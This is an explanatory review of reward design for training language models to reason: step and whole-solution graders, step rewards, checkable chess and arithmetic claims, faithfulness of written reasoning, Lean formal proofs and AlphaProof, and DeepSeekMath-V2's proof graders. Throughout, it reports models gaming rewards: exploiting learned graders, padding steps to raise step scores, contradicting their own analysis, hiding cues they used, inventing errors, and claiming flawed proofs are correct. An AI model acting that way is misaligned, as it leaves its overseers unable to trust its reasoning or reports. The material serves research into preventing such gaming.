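Lower trace error may also help a system decide when to abstain. When the imitation-trained model declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the step grader was least confident, the final-answer error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The same rule gave only a threefold reduction for the model trained on final answers from five examples.

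### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4 to generate solutions and did not train it with reinforcement learning. The model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each grader selected the solution it scored highest for each problem.

The step grader's choice was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the whole-solution grader and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead grew with the number of samples. On the easiest problems, the whole-solution grader got slightly worse with more samples, which suggests that a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it would score highly.

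These two graders had learned from different data. The step grader trained on the deliberately misleading solutions in PRM800K, and the whole-solution grader on a random set about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with small models, in which three graders saw identical solutions with different labels:

- The first received a label for each step up to the first mistake, supplied by the large step grader.
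- The second received one label per solution from the same large grader, which approved a solution only if it accepted every step.
- The third received one label per solution from a check of the final answer.

The grader trained on step labels was the most accurate for every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The second grader was clearly more accurate than the third, whose labels counted some solutions with wrong reasoning as correct. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error, so a label that only marks the whole solution as wrong adds little information.

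The advantage also held on exams that appeared after the collection of GPT-4's pretraining data. Each grader chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Step grader | Whole-solution grader | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
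| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The whole-solution grader did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and only the competition questions put it ahead overall.

Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of grader. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of step labelling, since in their own small-scale experiments a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of final-answer supervision. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and had step labels on 75,000 solutions, about 48 times as many as Uesato and colleagues.

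Their experiments support using a step grader to choose among finished solutions, but they do not test training a model on the grader's scores. The grader that accepted "Thank you." failed when it was used for that kind of training.

### Step rewards in a small model

Palandye and colleagues did train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning. They ran GRPO on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and changed only the reward:

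R = λ R_step + (1 − λ) R_answer

R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. R_step is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the dataset's reference solution, with a penalty when the model writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. λ sets the relative weight of the two rewards.

| Reward | Final-answer accuracy | Valid traces (45 questions) | Difference in length from reference, in steps |
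|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Final answer only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 |
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 |

Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, ten points above final-answer rewards. But they gave the lowest trace validity, the share of solutions free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. Only 10 of 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 after final-answer training. The abstract of *Reward Granularity in RLVR* states the opposite, that step rewards led to more valid steps and to lengths closer to the reference.

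Even the share of steps that earned the step reward was lower after step-only training (0.64) than after final-answer training (0.77). The formula for R_step may explain some of the extra length. If three of four steps match the reference, the reward is 0.75. Repeating one of the matching steps raises the reward to 0.80 (four of five) without improving the solution. The length penalty limits this repetition but does not eliminate it.

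Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown. They describe their own ten-point gap as only indicative. The low score for λ = 0.1, which they attribute to conflicting signals, could easily be chance. The step reward also used more information, because it compared the model's work with a complete human solution, whose last calculation normally gives the final answer. The experiment is mild evidence that detailed rewards help a very small model find answers. It also suggests that a model can match individual calculations without producing a coherent argument.

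### DeepSeek's case against learned graders

DeepSeek used no trained graders for reasoning problems in R1-Zero or R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for rejecting step graders:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and labels from people do not scale.
3. A model in training will inevitably find ways to exploit a learned grader. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

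DeepSeek accepts that step graders are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but says that in its large training runs the benefit was small relative to the extra computation. It presents this as its own experience and does not conclude that step graders cannot work. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for these attempts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Newer work answers the first two objections by getting step scores without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model π_φ as the grader and compares its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model. The reward for a token is

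r_t = β log (π_φ(y_t | x, y_before_t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_before_t))

where β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards over a solution predicts whether the final answer is right. Suppose that after "47 × 6 =" the grader gives 272 a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.3. The reward for 272 is then β log(1/3), or −1.10β. Adding up the token rewards gives a score for any stretch of text, so nobody has to define a step in advance.

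Collecting the data and training this grader took about 38 times less computation than Math-Shepherd's method of sampling continuations. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. But the version that took the least computation beat majority voting only when its scores were used to weight the votes.

A reinforcement learning method called PRIME (unrelated to the benchmark of that name in the previous section) uses the same idea during training. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it, a checker marks the final answers in each batch, and the grader trains on those marks while the model trains. This partly answers the third objection. If the model produces text that scores highly but leads to wrong answers, the next updates should train the grader to score it lower. Like any grader trained on final answers, it can still learn to score bad reasoning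 highly.

Another reply is the minimum-score method of Cheng and colleagues, which still needed some checked answers to prevent reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues describe Self-PRM, in which models trained by reinforcement learning develop some ability to grade steps themselves. This might make a separate grader unnecessary. DeepSeek's third objection remains the strongest, and the safest replies to it keep a checked final answer in the reward.

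### Rewarding steps that a program can check

Verifiable process supervision needs no learned grader because the model writes its reasoning in a form that a program can check. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* tests it mainly on chess. The model first imitates 10,000 synthetic analyses. Each considers three candidate moves in a fixed format, with claims about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts these claims and compares them with the rules of chess and the output of a chess engine.

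The total reward is

R = R_format + R_answer + λ Σ_k w_k r_k

where r_k is the score for claims of type k and the weights w_k add up to 1. The program gives more weight to the types of claim on which the model does worst. It keeps a running average score μ_k for each type and sets w_k in proportion to exp((1 − μ_k)/T), with a minimum so that no type drops out. If T is 0.5 and two types have average scores of 0.9 and 0.4, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

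The table compares this method with GRPO on the choice of move alone. Both start from the same imitation stage. The last column shows how often the model chose the move with the highest chance of winning according to its own analysis.

| Model | Training after imitation | Best move found | Error in stated winning chances | Move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
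| Qwen3-8B | Choice of move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Move and checked claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | None | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | Choice of move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | Move and checked claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. After this training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Rewarding the claims as well kept the accuracy gain and fixed the analysis.

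A smaller experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B gave a similar but milder result.

| Training | Correct final answers | Correct arithmetic in steps | Final answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then final-answer rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then final-answer and step rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, final-answer training slightly improved the arithmetic in the steps, from 63.8% to 65.8%, but reduced the agreement between the reasoning and the final answer. This contradicts the abstract, according to which the arithmetic got worse.

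Models can be expected to improve on the claims that earn them rewards, so a separate test with three language models as judges makes the result more convincing. The judges scored chess explanations from models with equal accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the explanations averaged 3.4 out of 5 after training on checked claims and 2.6 after final-answer training without the imitation stage. For the Llama model, the averages were 3.3 and 2.3. Because the training on checked claims also included the imitation stage, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the step rewards.

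The length limit also affected what models learned from rewards for the move alone. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B often listed legal moves without analysing them. Its solutions of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time and those over 1,024 tokens only 27% of the time, though harder positions may also have led to longer solutions. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model reached about the same accuracy with solutions of around 200 tokens, but training failed with a limit of 512.

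The method's main limitation is that someone must design the format and supply a correct value for each claim. A chess engine or an arithmetic program can supply these values, but most written arguments have no such reference.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A solution can have correct steps that played no part in producing its answer. A model that has memorized 47 × 36 = 1692 might write out the four correct steps without using them. The trace error would be zero, but changing 282 to 272 in the text would not change the final answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, whatever the model writes.

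*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes causally important reasoning, which the answer depends on, from verifiable reasoning, whose written steps let an outside reader reach the same answer. Final-answer rewards alone ensured neither. Both properties improved during reinforcement learning when the model had first trained by imitation, and adding rewards for the two properties also helped. The benefit of imitation fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that models that started from human solutions had fewer wrong steps.

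Other studies disagree about whether final-answer training makes reasoning more or less faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarises work by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) in which faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off. Their models also exploited cues without mentioning them in the reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness generally fell as models that work with images and text were trained for accuracy. The studies use different models and measures of faithfulness, which may account for part of the disagreement.

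*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines cases on science benchmarks where models reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a value and checking that it fits. It suggests that final-answer rewards encourage this, just as they encourage guessing instead of abstaining. This is a conjecture, since the study did not train models with different rewards to test it.

Rewarding faithfulness directly has given mixed results. The study of image-and-text models gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it, but the models learned shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Why2Speak* (2026) based the reward on how much a model's decisions changed when its written reasoning was altered. Faithfulness did not improve, probably because the model could raise this reward by relying on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever its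 content. A fair test therefore needs a control that replaces the reasoning with filler text.

*FaithRL* (2026) had more success by working on individual steps. It reinforces only faithful steps in successful solutions, concentrates penalties on unfaithful ones, and balances the rewards for answering and refusing. The share of faithful steps rose by 31.1% on problems like those in training but by only 6.5% on other kinds. The method mainly addresses whether steps are valid, which is easier to reward than whether they caused the answer.

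*Why2Speak* also repeated its accuracy training with three random seeds and found larger differences between those runs than between the types of reward. This is another reason to distrust comparisons based on single runs, including the one by Palandye and colleagues.

### A guide by goal

Uesato and colleagues suggest using final-answer feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step-based feedback otherwise. Whether a correct final answer is a complete measure depends on what the user needs. An engineer may need only the correct number from a calculation, but a student who asks for an explanation also needs correct steps.

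| Goal | Where to start | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with a reliable checker | Final-answer rewards | Some right answers will hide wrong steps |
| The best of many finished solutions | A step grader for selection only | Every question needs many samples |
| Sound steps in a field with exact rules | Imitation of a fixed format, then rewards for checked claims and the final answer | Someone must design the format and supply correct values |
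| Sound steps without exact rules | Imitation of good solutions, then a step grader combined with checked final answers | The model may learn to exploit the grader |
| Low labelling cost | Final-answer labels, which can also train a step grader | Bad reasoning with a right answer counts as good |
| Low risk of gaming | A rule-based checker, with any learned grader used only after training | The checker's own flaws remain |
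| Reasoning that shows how the model reached its answer | Tests that alter the steps and compare the effect with filler text | No reward has reliably produced it |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that mixed rewards are hard to balance and can conflict, so combining final-answer and step rewards does not automatically give the benefits of both. A developer who adds step rewards should compare several training runs with and without them, and have at least two people read a sample of the solutions with right answers. A developer who checked only final-answer accuracy would have missed the contradictory chess analyses and ranked Palandye and colleagues' least coherent model first.

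## Training on proofs and questions without an answer key

A checker can compare a numerical answer such as 1692 with a stored one, but this doesn't work for a proof that √2 is irrational. Every attempt ends with the same known conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong. Explanations and open-ended analyses are also hard to check against a stored answer, because two good responses may have hardly a sentence in common. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

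Developers have three main ways to reward such work.

| Route | Source of the reward | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks every step | Translating problems into a formal language, and long searches | The formal statement may not mean what its author intended |
| Trained proof grader | A model that reads the proof and looks for errors | Expert labels at first, then many checks per proof | The grader misses some errors |
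| Reward without a checker | A model that applies written criteria, or the probability of a reference answer | Writing the criteria or collecting the answers | The reward can rise while the answers get no better |

### Formal proof and AlphaProof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. In the language Lean, a user writes the theorem as code and then applies tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. Lean builds a complete record of the argument from these tactics, and a core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. A single arithmetic tactic proves 47 × 36 = 1692 but fails on 47 × 36 = 1682, regardless of how convincing the surrounding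 text is.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof in Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes the current state of a proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail and concentrates on the most promising branches.

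The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, mainly by next-token prediction. It then imitated about 300,000 tactics from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The reinforcement learning stage repeated this loop:

1. A scheduler picks a formal problem and decides at random whether the system should prove or disprove it. It favours new problems and those that the system solves only some of the time.
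2. The search runs until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Problems with more failures get a larger budget.
3. Lean checks any proof or disproof.
4. The network trains to predict the tactics in the successful attempts. Failed attempts have no effect.

The network learns tactics by imitating its own successes, as in STaR, but the search can find proofs that the network would rarely produce by sampling alone. The reward is −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into two parts, only the longer part counts. If the parts need three and five more tactics, the total is −6 including the split, while an even split into four and four would give −5. This encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

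This loop needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language, which produced about 80 million formal ones. To improve the translator, they had it translate problems that experts had already formalised, and kept the translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert version. On 50 olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time overall, 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. Wrong translations were still useful for training because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

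The translations took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and the main reinforcement learning stage about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hard problems took a lot more computation afterwards, because a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each, such as simpler or more general versions, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them. The table shows the share of problems solved with different average compute budgets.

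| Computation per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. Experts had translated the problems by hand, so the result does not show how well the automatic translator works. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past olympiads (20.3%, compared with 72.6% in algebra).

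Later formal systems did better. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 IMO. According to the news list on Lean's website, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems during the competition.

### What the proof checker guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel has no bug. The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof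 of the wrong statement then passes.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Checking a theorem's formal statement alone can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines.

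The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows what a thorough check involves. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day against four criteria:

- **The statement is correct.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
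- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Several independent checkers accepted it. For two of these checkers, a separate formal proof, which assumes set theory, shows that they never accept an invalid argument.

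The checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this test, a proof could add its conclusion as a new axiom. AlphaProof's final check includes the same test. All these checks would accept a valid proof from any source, so passing them is not evidence for a particular training method.

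### A trained grader for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and the second route trains a model to grade such proofs directly. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from online competition archives and had a model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

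They then trained a grader, which they call the verifier, with GRPO. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the response has the required format. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the grader earns the full reward for a score of 0 even if it invents the error it describes.

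To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues also had experts score some of the grader's critiques, and trained a second grader on these scores. The second grader checks whether the errors alleged in a critique exist and whether they justify the score given to the proof. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating and continued training. The second grader's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. But training had rewarded the first grader for high ratings from the second.

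### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting errors

Next, they trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's scores as the reward. When they asked it to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score and m is the quality of its self-assessment according to the second check. The table shows the highest possible rewards, with m = 1.

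| Grader's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer gives the same score as the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The writer receives some reward for admitting a fatal error but much more for fixing it, which encourages it to find and repair errors before it finishes.

The reward does not encourage the writer to state its confidence precisely. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being graded 1 and a 40% chance of being graded 0. The expected value of the term 1 − |s′ − s| is 0.6 if the writer claims 1 and 0.5 if it claims 0.5. Under the Brier score described earlier, the best claim would be 60%. The self-assessment is also compared with the grader's score rather than the proof's actual correctness, so the writer still earns the full reward if it and the grader miss the same error.

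### More computation to label harder proofs

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues first had experts label them with help from the grader's critiques, then automated the process:

1. The grader assesses each new proof many times.
2. The second check examines every critique that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the critique is valid.
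3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no critique survives the check, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labelling, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. It works because confirming an alleged error is easier than finding one. If the grader has a 5% chance of finding a certain error in each reading, and the readings are independent, it has a 96% chance of finding the error at least once in 64 readings. But if the grader can't recognize the error, more readings won't help, and the flawed proof enters the training set labelled as correct.

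The finished model used the same approach on competition problems. It started by writing 64 proofs for each problem and assessing each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments per problem before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts graded the final proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
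|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The IMO result equals 35 of 42 points, the same score as Google DeepMind and OpenAI that year. In July 2026, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 became the first model with a perfect IMO score, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score and that seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore no longer a leading system, but its published training method is unusually detailed.

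### Written criteria and self-grading

Outside mathematics, a model can grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. A simple reward adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Suppose the task is to explain why 47 × 36 is divisible by 9. A rubric might give 0.4 for pointing out that 36 is divisible by 9, 0.4 for making no false statements and 0.2 for clarity. An answer that adds up the digits of the product, 1692, to get 18 is just as valid but earns only 0.6. If the grader overlooks a false statement in an answer, that answer keeps 0.4 it should have lost.

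The *QUBRIC* project, whose difficulty filter an earlier section described, trains on such scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe graders that write their own rubric for each question. They find that models that reason better also tend to grade better. Most graders do much worse when the subject, difficulty or format differs from their training data, which is a serious problem for a method meant to cover open-ended questions.

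A model can also supply its own reward, for example by treating the most common answer among its samples as correct. If six of eight solutions to 47 × 36 end in 1682 and two in the correct answer, 1692, GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of +0.58 and each right one −1.73, so training makes the error more common. Wang and colleagues warn in *Native Reasoning Models* that rewards for confidence or agreement can reinforce a model's initial biases and reduce the variety of its answers.

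### Rewards from a reference answer

*Native Reasoning Models* uses a reference answer without requiring the model's answer to match it. The model writes its reasoning z, and the program then measures how probable each token of the reference answer a is after that reasoning:

c_j = π_θ(a_j | x, z, a_before_j)

Reasoning earns a reward if it makes the reference answer more probable than it would be with no reasoning. This method needs only questions with good answers, which developers already have for imitation training, and no checker or grader.

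How the program combines the token probabilities matters a lot. Suppose a reference answer has nine easy tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one hard token at 0.1. One piece of reasoning raises only the easy tokens, to 0.95 each, and another raises only the hard token, to 0.5.

| How the probabilities are combined | No reasoning | Easy tokens improve | Hard token improves |
|---|---|---|---|
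| Average | 0.82 | 0.865 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Average weighted by −log of the original probability | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The plain average gives a slightly higher score to the reasoning that didn't help predict the hard token. Training with this reward led to short, repetitive reasoning, while training with the other two rewards kept the reasoning long and varied.

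Wang and colleagues trained three base models on the same 200,000 questions and answers. The table shows averages of their scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the answers | 34.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Plain average (the earlier method RLPR) | 33.6 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
| Geometric mean | 35.4 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Weighted average | 38.2 | 46.3 | 54.5 |

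The paper's own averages for the two Llama models are about two points higher, with the same ranking. The largest gain was on school word problems, where the weighted average raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 29.0% to 76.0%. On PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, the model gained less than a point.

Most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about essays or analyses. A reference-answer reward is also likely to undervalue reasoning that leads to an equally good answer in different words. Like a final-answer reward, it can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer.

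### Persuasive errors and independent grading

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that strong and weak models accept correct proofs at about the same rate, but strong models reject many more flawed ones. GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs in a set of 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, but its published scores imply that it rejected only about 66% of the flawed ones. If 5% of a model's proofs are correct, a grader with these rates would approve about seven wrong proofs for every correct one.

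Majority voting among several checks of a proof barely helps to find errors. If each check has an independent 30% chance of finding an error, a majority of five finds it only 16% of the time, but at least one finds it 83% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues therefore reject a proof as soon as any check finds an error. Their best version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter. With GPT-5-mini, it rejected 81.6% of flawed proofs, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell to 85.0%.

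Improvements in the training reward may disappear when a different judge scores the same answers. This happened in the reward-hacking case described earlier, where the reward stayed high while the scores from GPT-4o collapsed. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that its model wrote better proofs in a single attempt than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the grader used to train the model also scored those proofs, so the model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. The competition scores are stronger evidence because people graded those proofs.

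Human grades can also be wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had marked as correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the experts had missed, nine had minor errors, and two of the rejections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless.

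## Changing the pretraining objective itself

A reference-answer reward, like the one in *Native Reasoning Models*, needs only a question and a good answer. Ordinary text can supply both, with the text so far as the question and the next words as the answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to train reasoning during pretraining, on unlabelled documents. They also hope to fix a weakness of the next-token loss seen in the path puzzle described earlier, where having the correct earlier steps in the text kept models from learning to plan.

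### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, as Gloeckle and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the network reads the text once but has n output layers instead of one. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. The loss adds up their errors:

L(θ) = − Σ_t Σ_j log π_θ,j(y_(t+j−1) | y_before_t), for j from 1 to n

where π_θ,j is the prediction of output layer j. With n = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. In the path puzzle, the second output layer has to predict the second step before the first one appears in the text, so it can't just look up which point comes next.

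Gloeckle and colleagues used multi-token prediction to pretrain models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two programming benchmarks, than a comparable next-token model. They report that larger models gained more and that training took no longer, because the output layers share most of the network. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, was also pretrained with multi-token prediction.

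Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looking beyond the next token* that such methods either require changes to the network or make learning much harder. Their own method changes the training text instead.

### Putting the future into the training text

The Trelawney method copies a later piece of the text to an earlier position, between two special markers. If the correct path in a puzzle is 3 8 5 2 9, the altered version might read 3 (5 2) 8 5 2 9, where the parentheses stand for the markers. The model now has to predict 5 before 8 appears, so it has to work out where the path leads. Half of the training examples stay unchanged. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, except that it ignores the opening marker.

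After training, the model can generate text as usual, or the program can insert the opening marker and let the model write its own goal first. A user can also supply the goal. Thankaraj and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on path puzzles and on the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a graph. The table shows accuracy when the copied piece came from a random later position.

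| Task | Ordinary training | Trelawney, usual generation | Trelawney, goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short paths | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 long paths | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Graph algorithm, largest graphs | 27% | 47.6% | 51.2% |

Training the two models took nearly the same compute, since both saw the same number of examples and the copied pieces are short. But Thankaraj and colleagues further trained a finished model on narrow tasks and left pretraining to future work. Results also varied with the network. A model with 3 billion parameters solved the long paths without writing a goal first, while Mamba, a different type of network, stayed at chance on both the long paths and the 20-path puzzle.

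GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred Trelawney's children's stories to those from ordinary training 76.5% of the time when the model received a goal for the plot. Without a goal, GPT-4 preferred Trelawney's stories only 40.4% of the time (confidence interval 36.2–44.5%). Ordinary training therefore did better at storytelling without a goal, although a figure caption in the paper describes this ability as unharmed.

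### Thinking before predicting a token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turn next-token prediction into a problem with a checkable answer. The method, developed at Microsoft Research, repeats four steps:

1. Take a document and cut it off at some position.
2. Have the model write eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction of what comes next.
3. Give a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.
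4. Update the model with GRPO.

In one example, the text stops after "we can go over some", and the model's candidates for the next word include "examples", "steps" and "methods". The model receives the reward only if it predicts the word the writer used, even if the others also make sense.

Dong and colleagues used 4,428 competition problems with solutions and kept only positions where a small model was uncertain about the next token. They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already reason because it had been distilled from R1. The table shows how often the models predicted the right token on new text from the same collection.

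| Model | Thought first | Least difficult positions | Most difficult positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Before training | Yes | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| After training | Yes | 45.1% | 23.8% |

Most of the training went into making thought usable for this task at all. The final gain over predicting immediately was about three and a half points, and it took a great deal of compute. Each thought could have up to 8,192 tokens, and the model could write about 65,000 tokens in total to learn from a single token of text, whereas ordinary pretraining learns from every token in one pass.

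The trained model also improved on general tests using a chain of thought, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA. On 200 questions with checkable answers, it scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the starting model. Ordinary RLVR then added about two points to the trained model's score and 1.5 to the starting model's.

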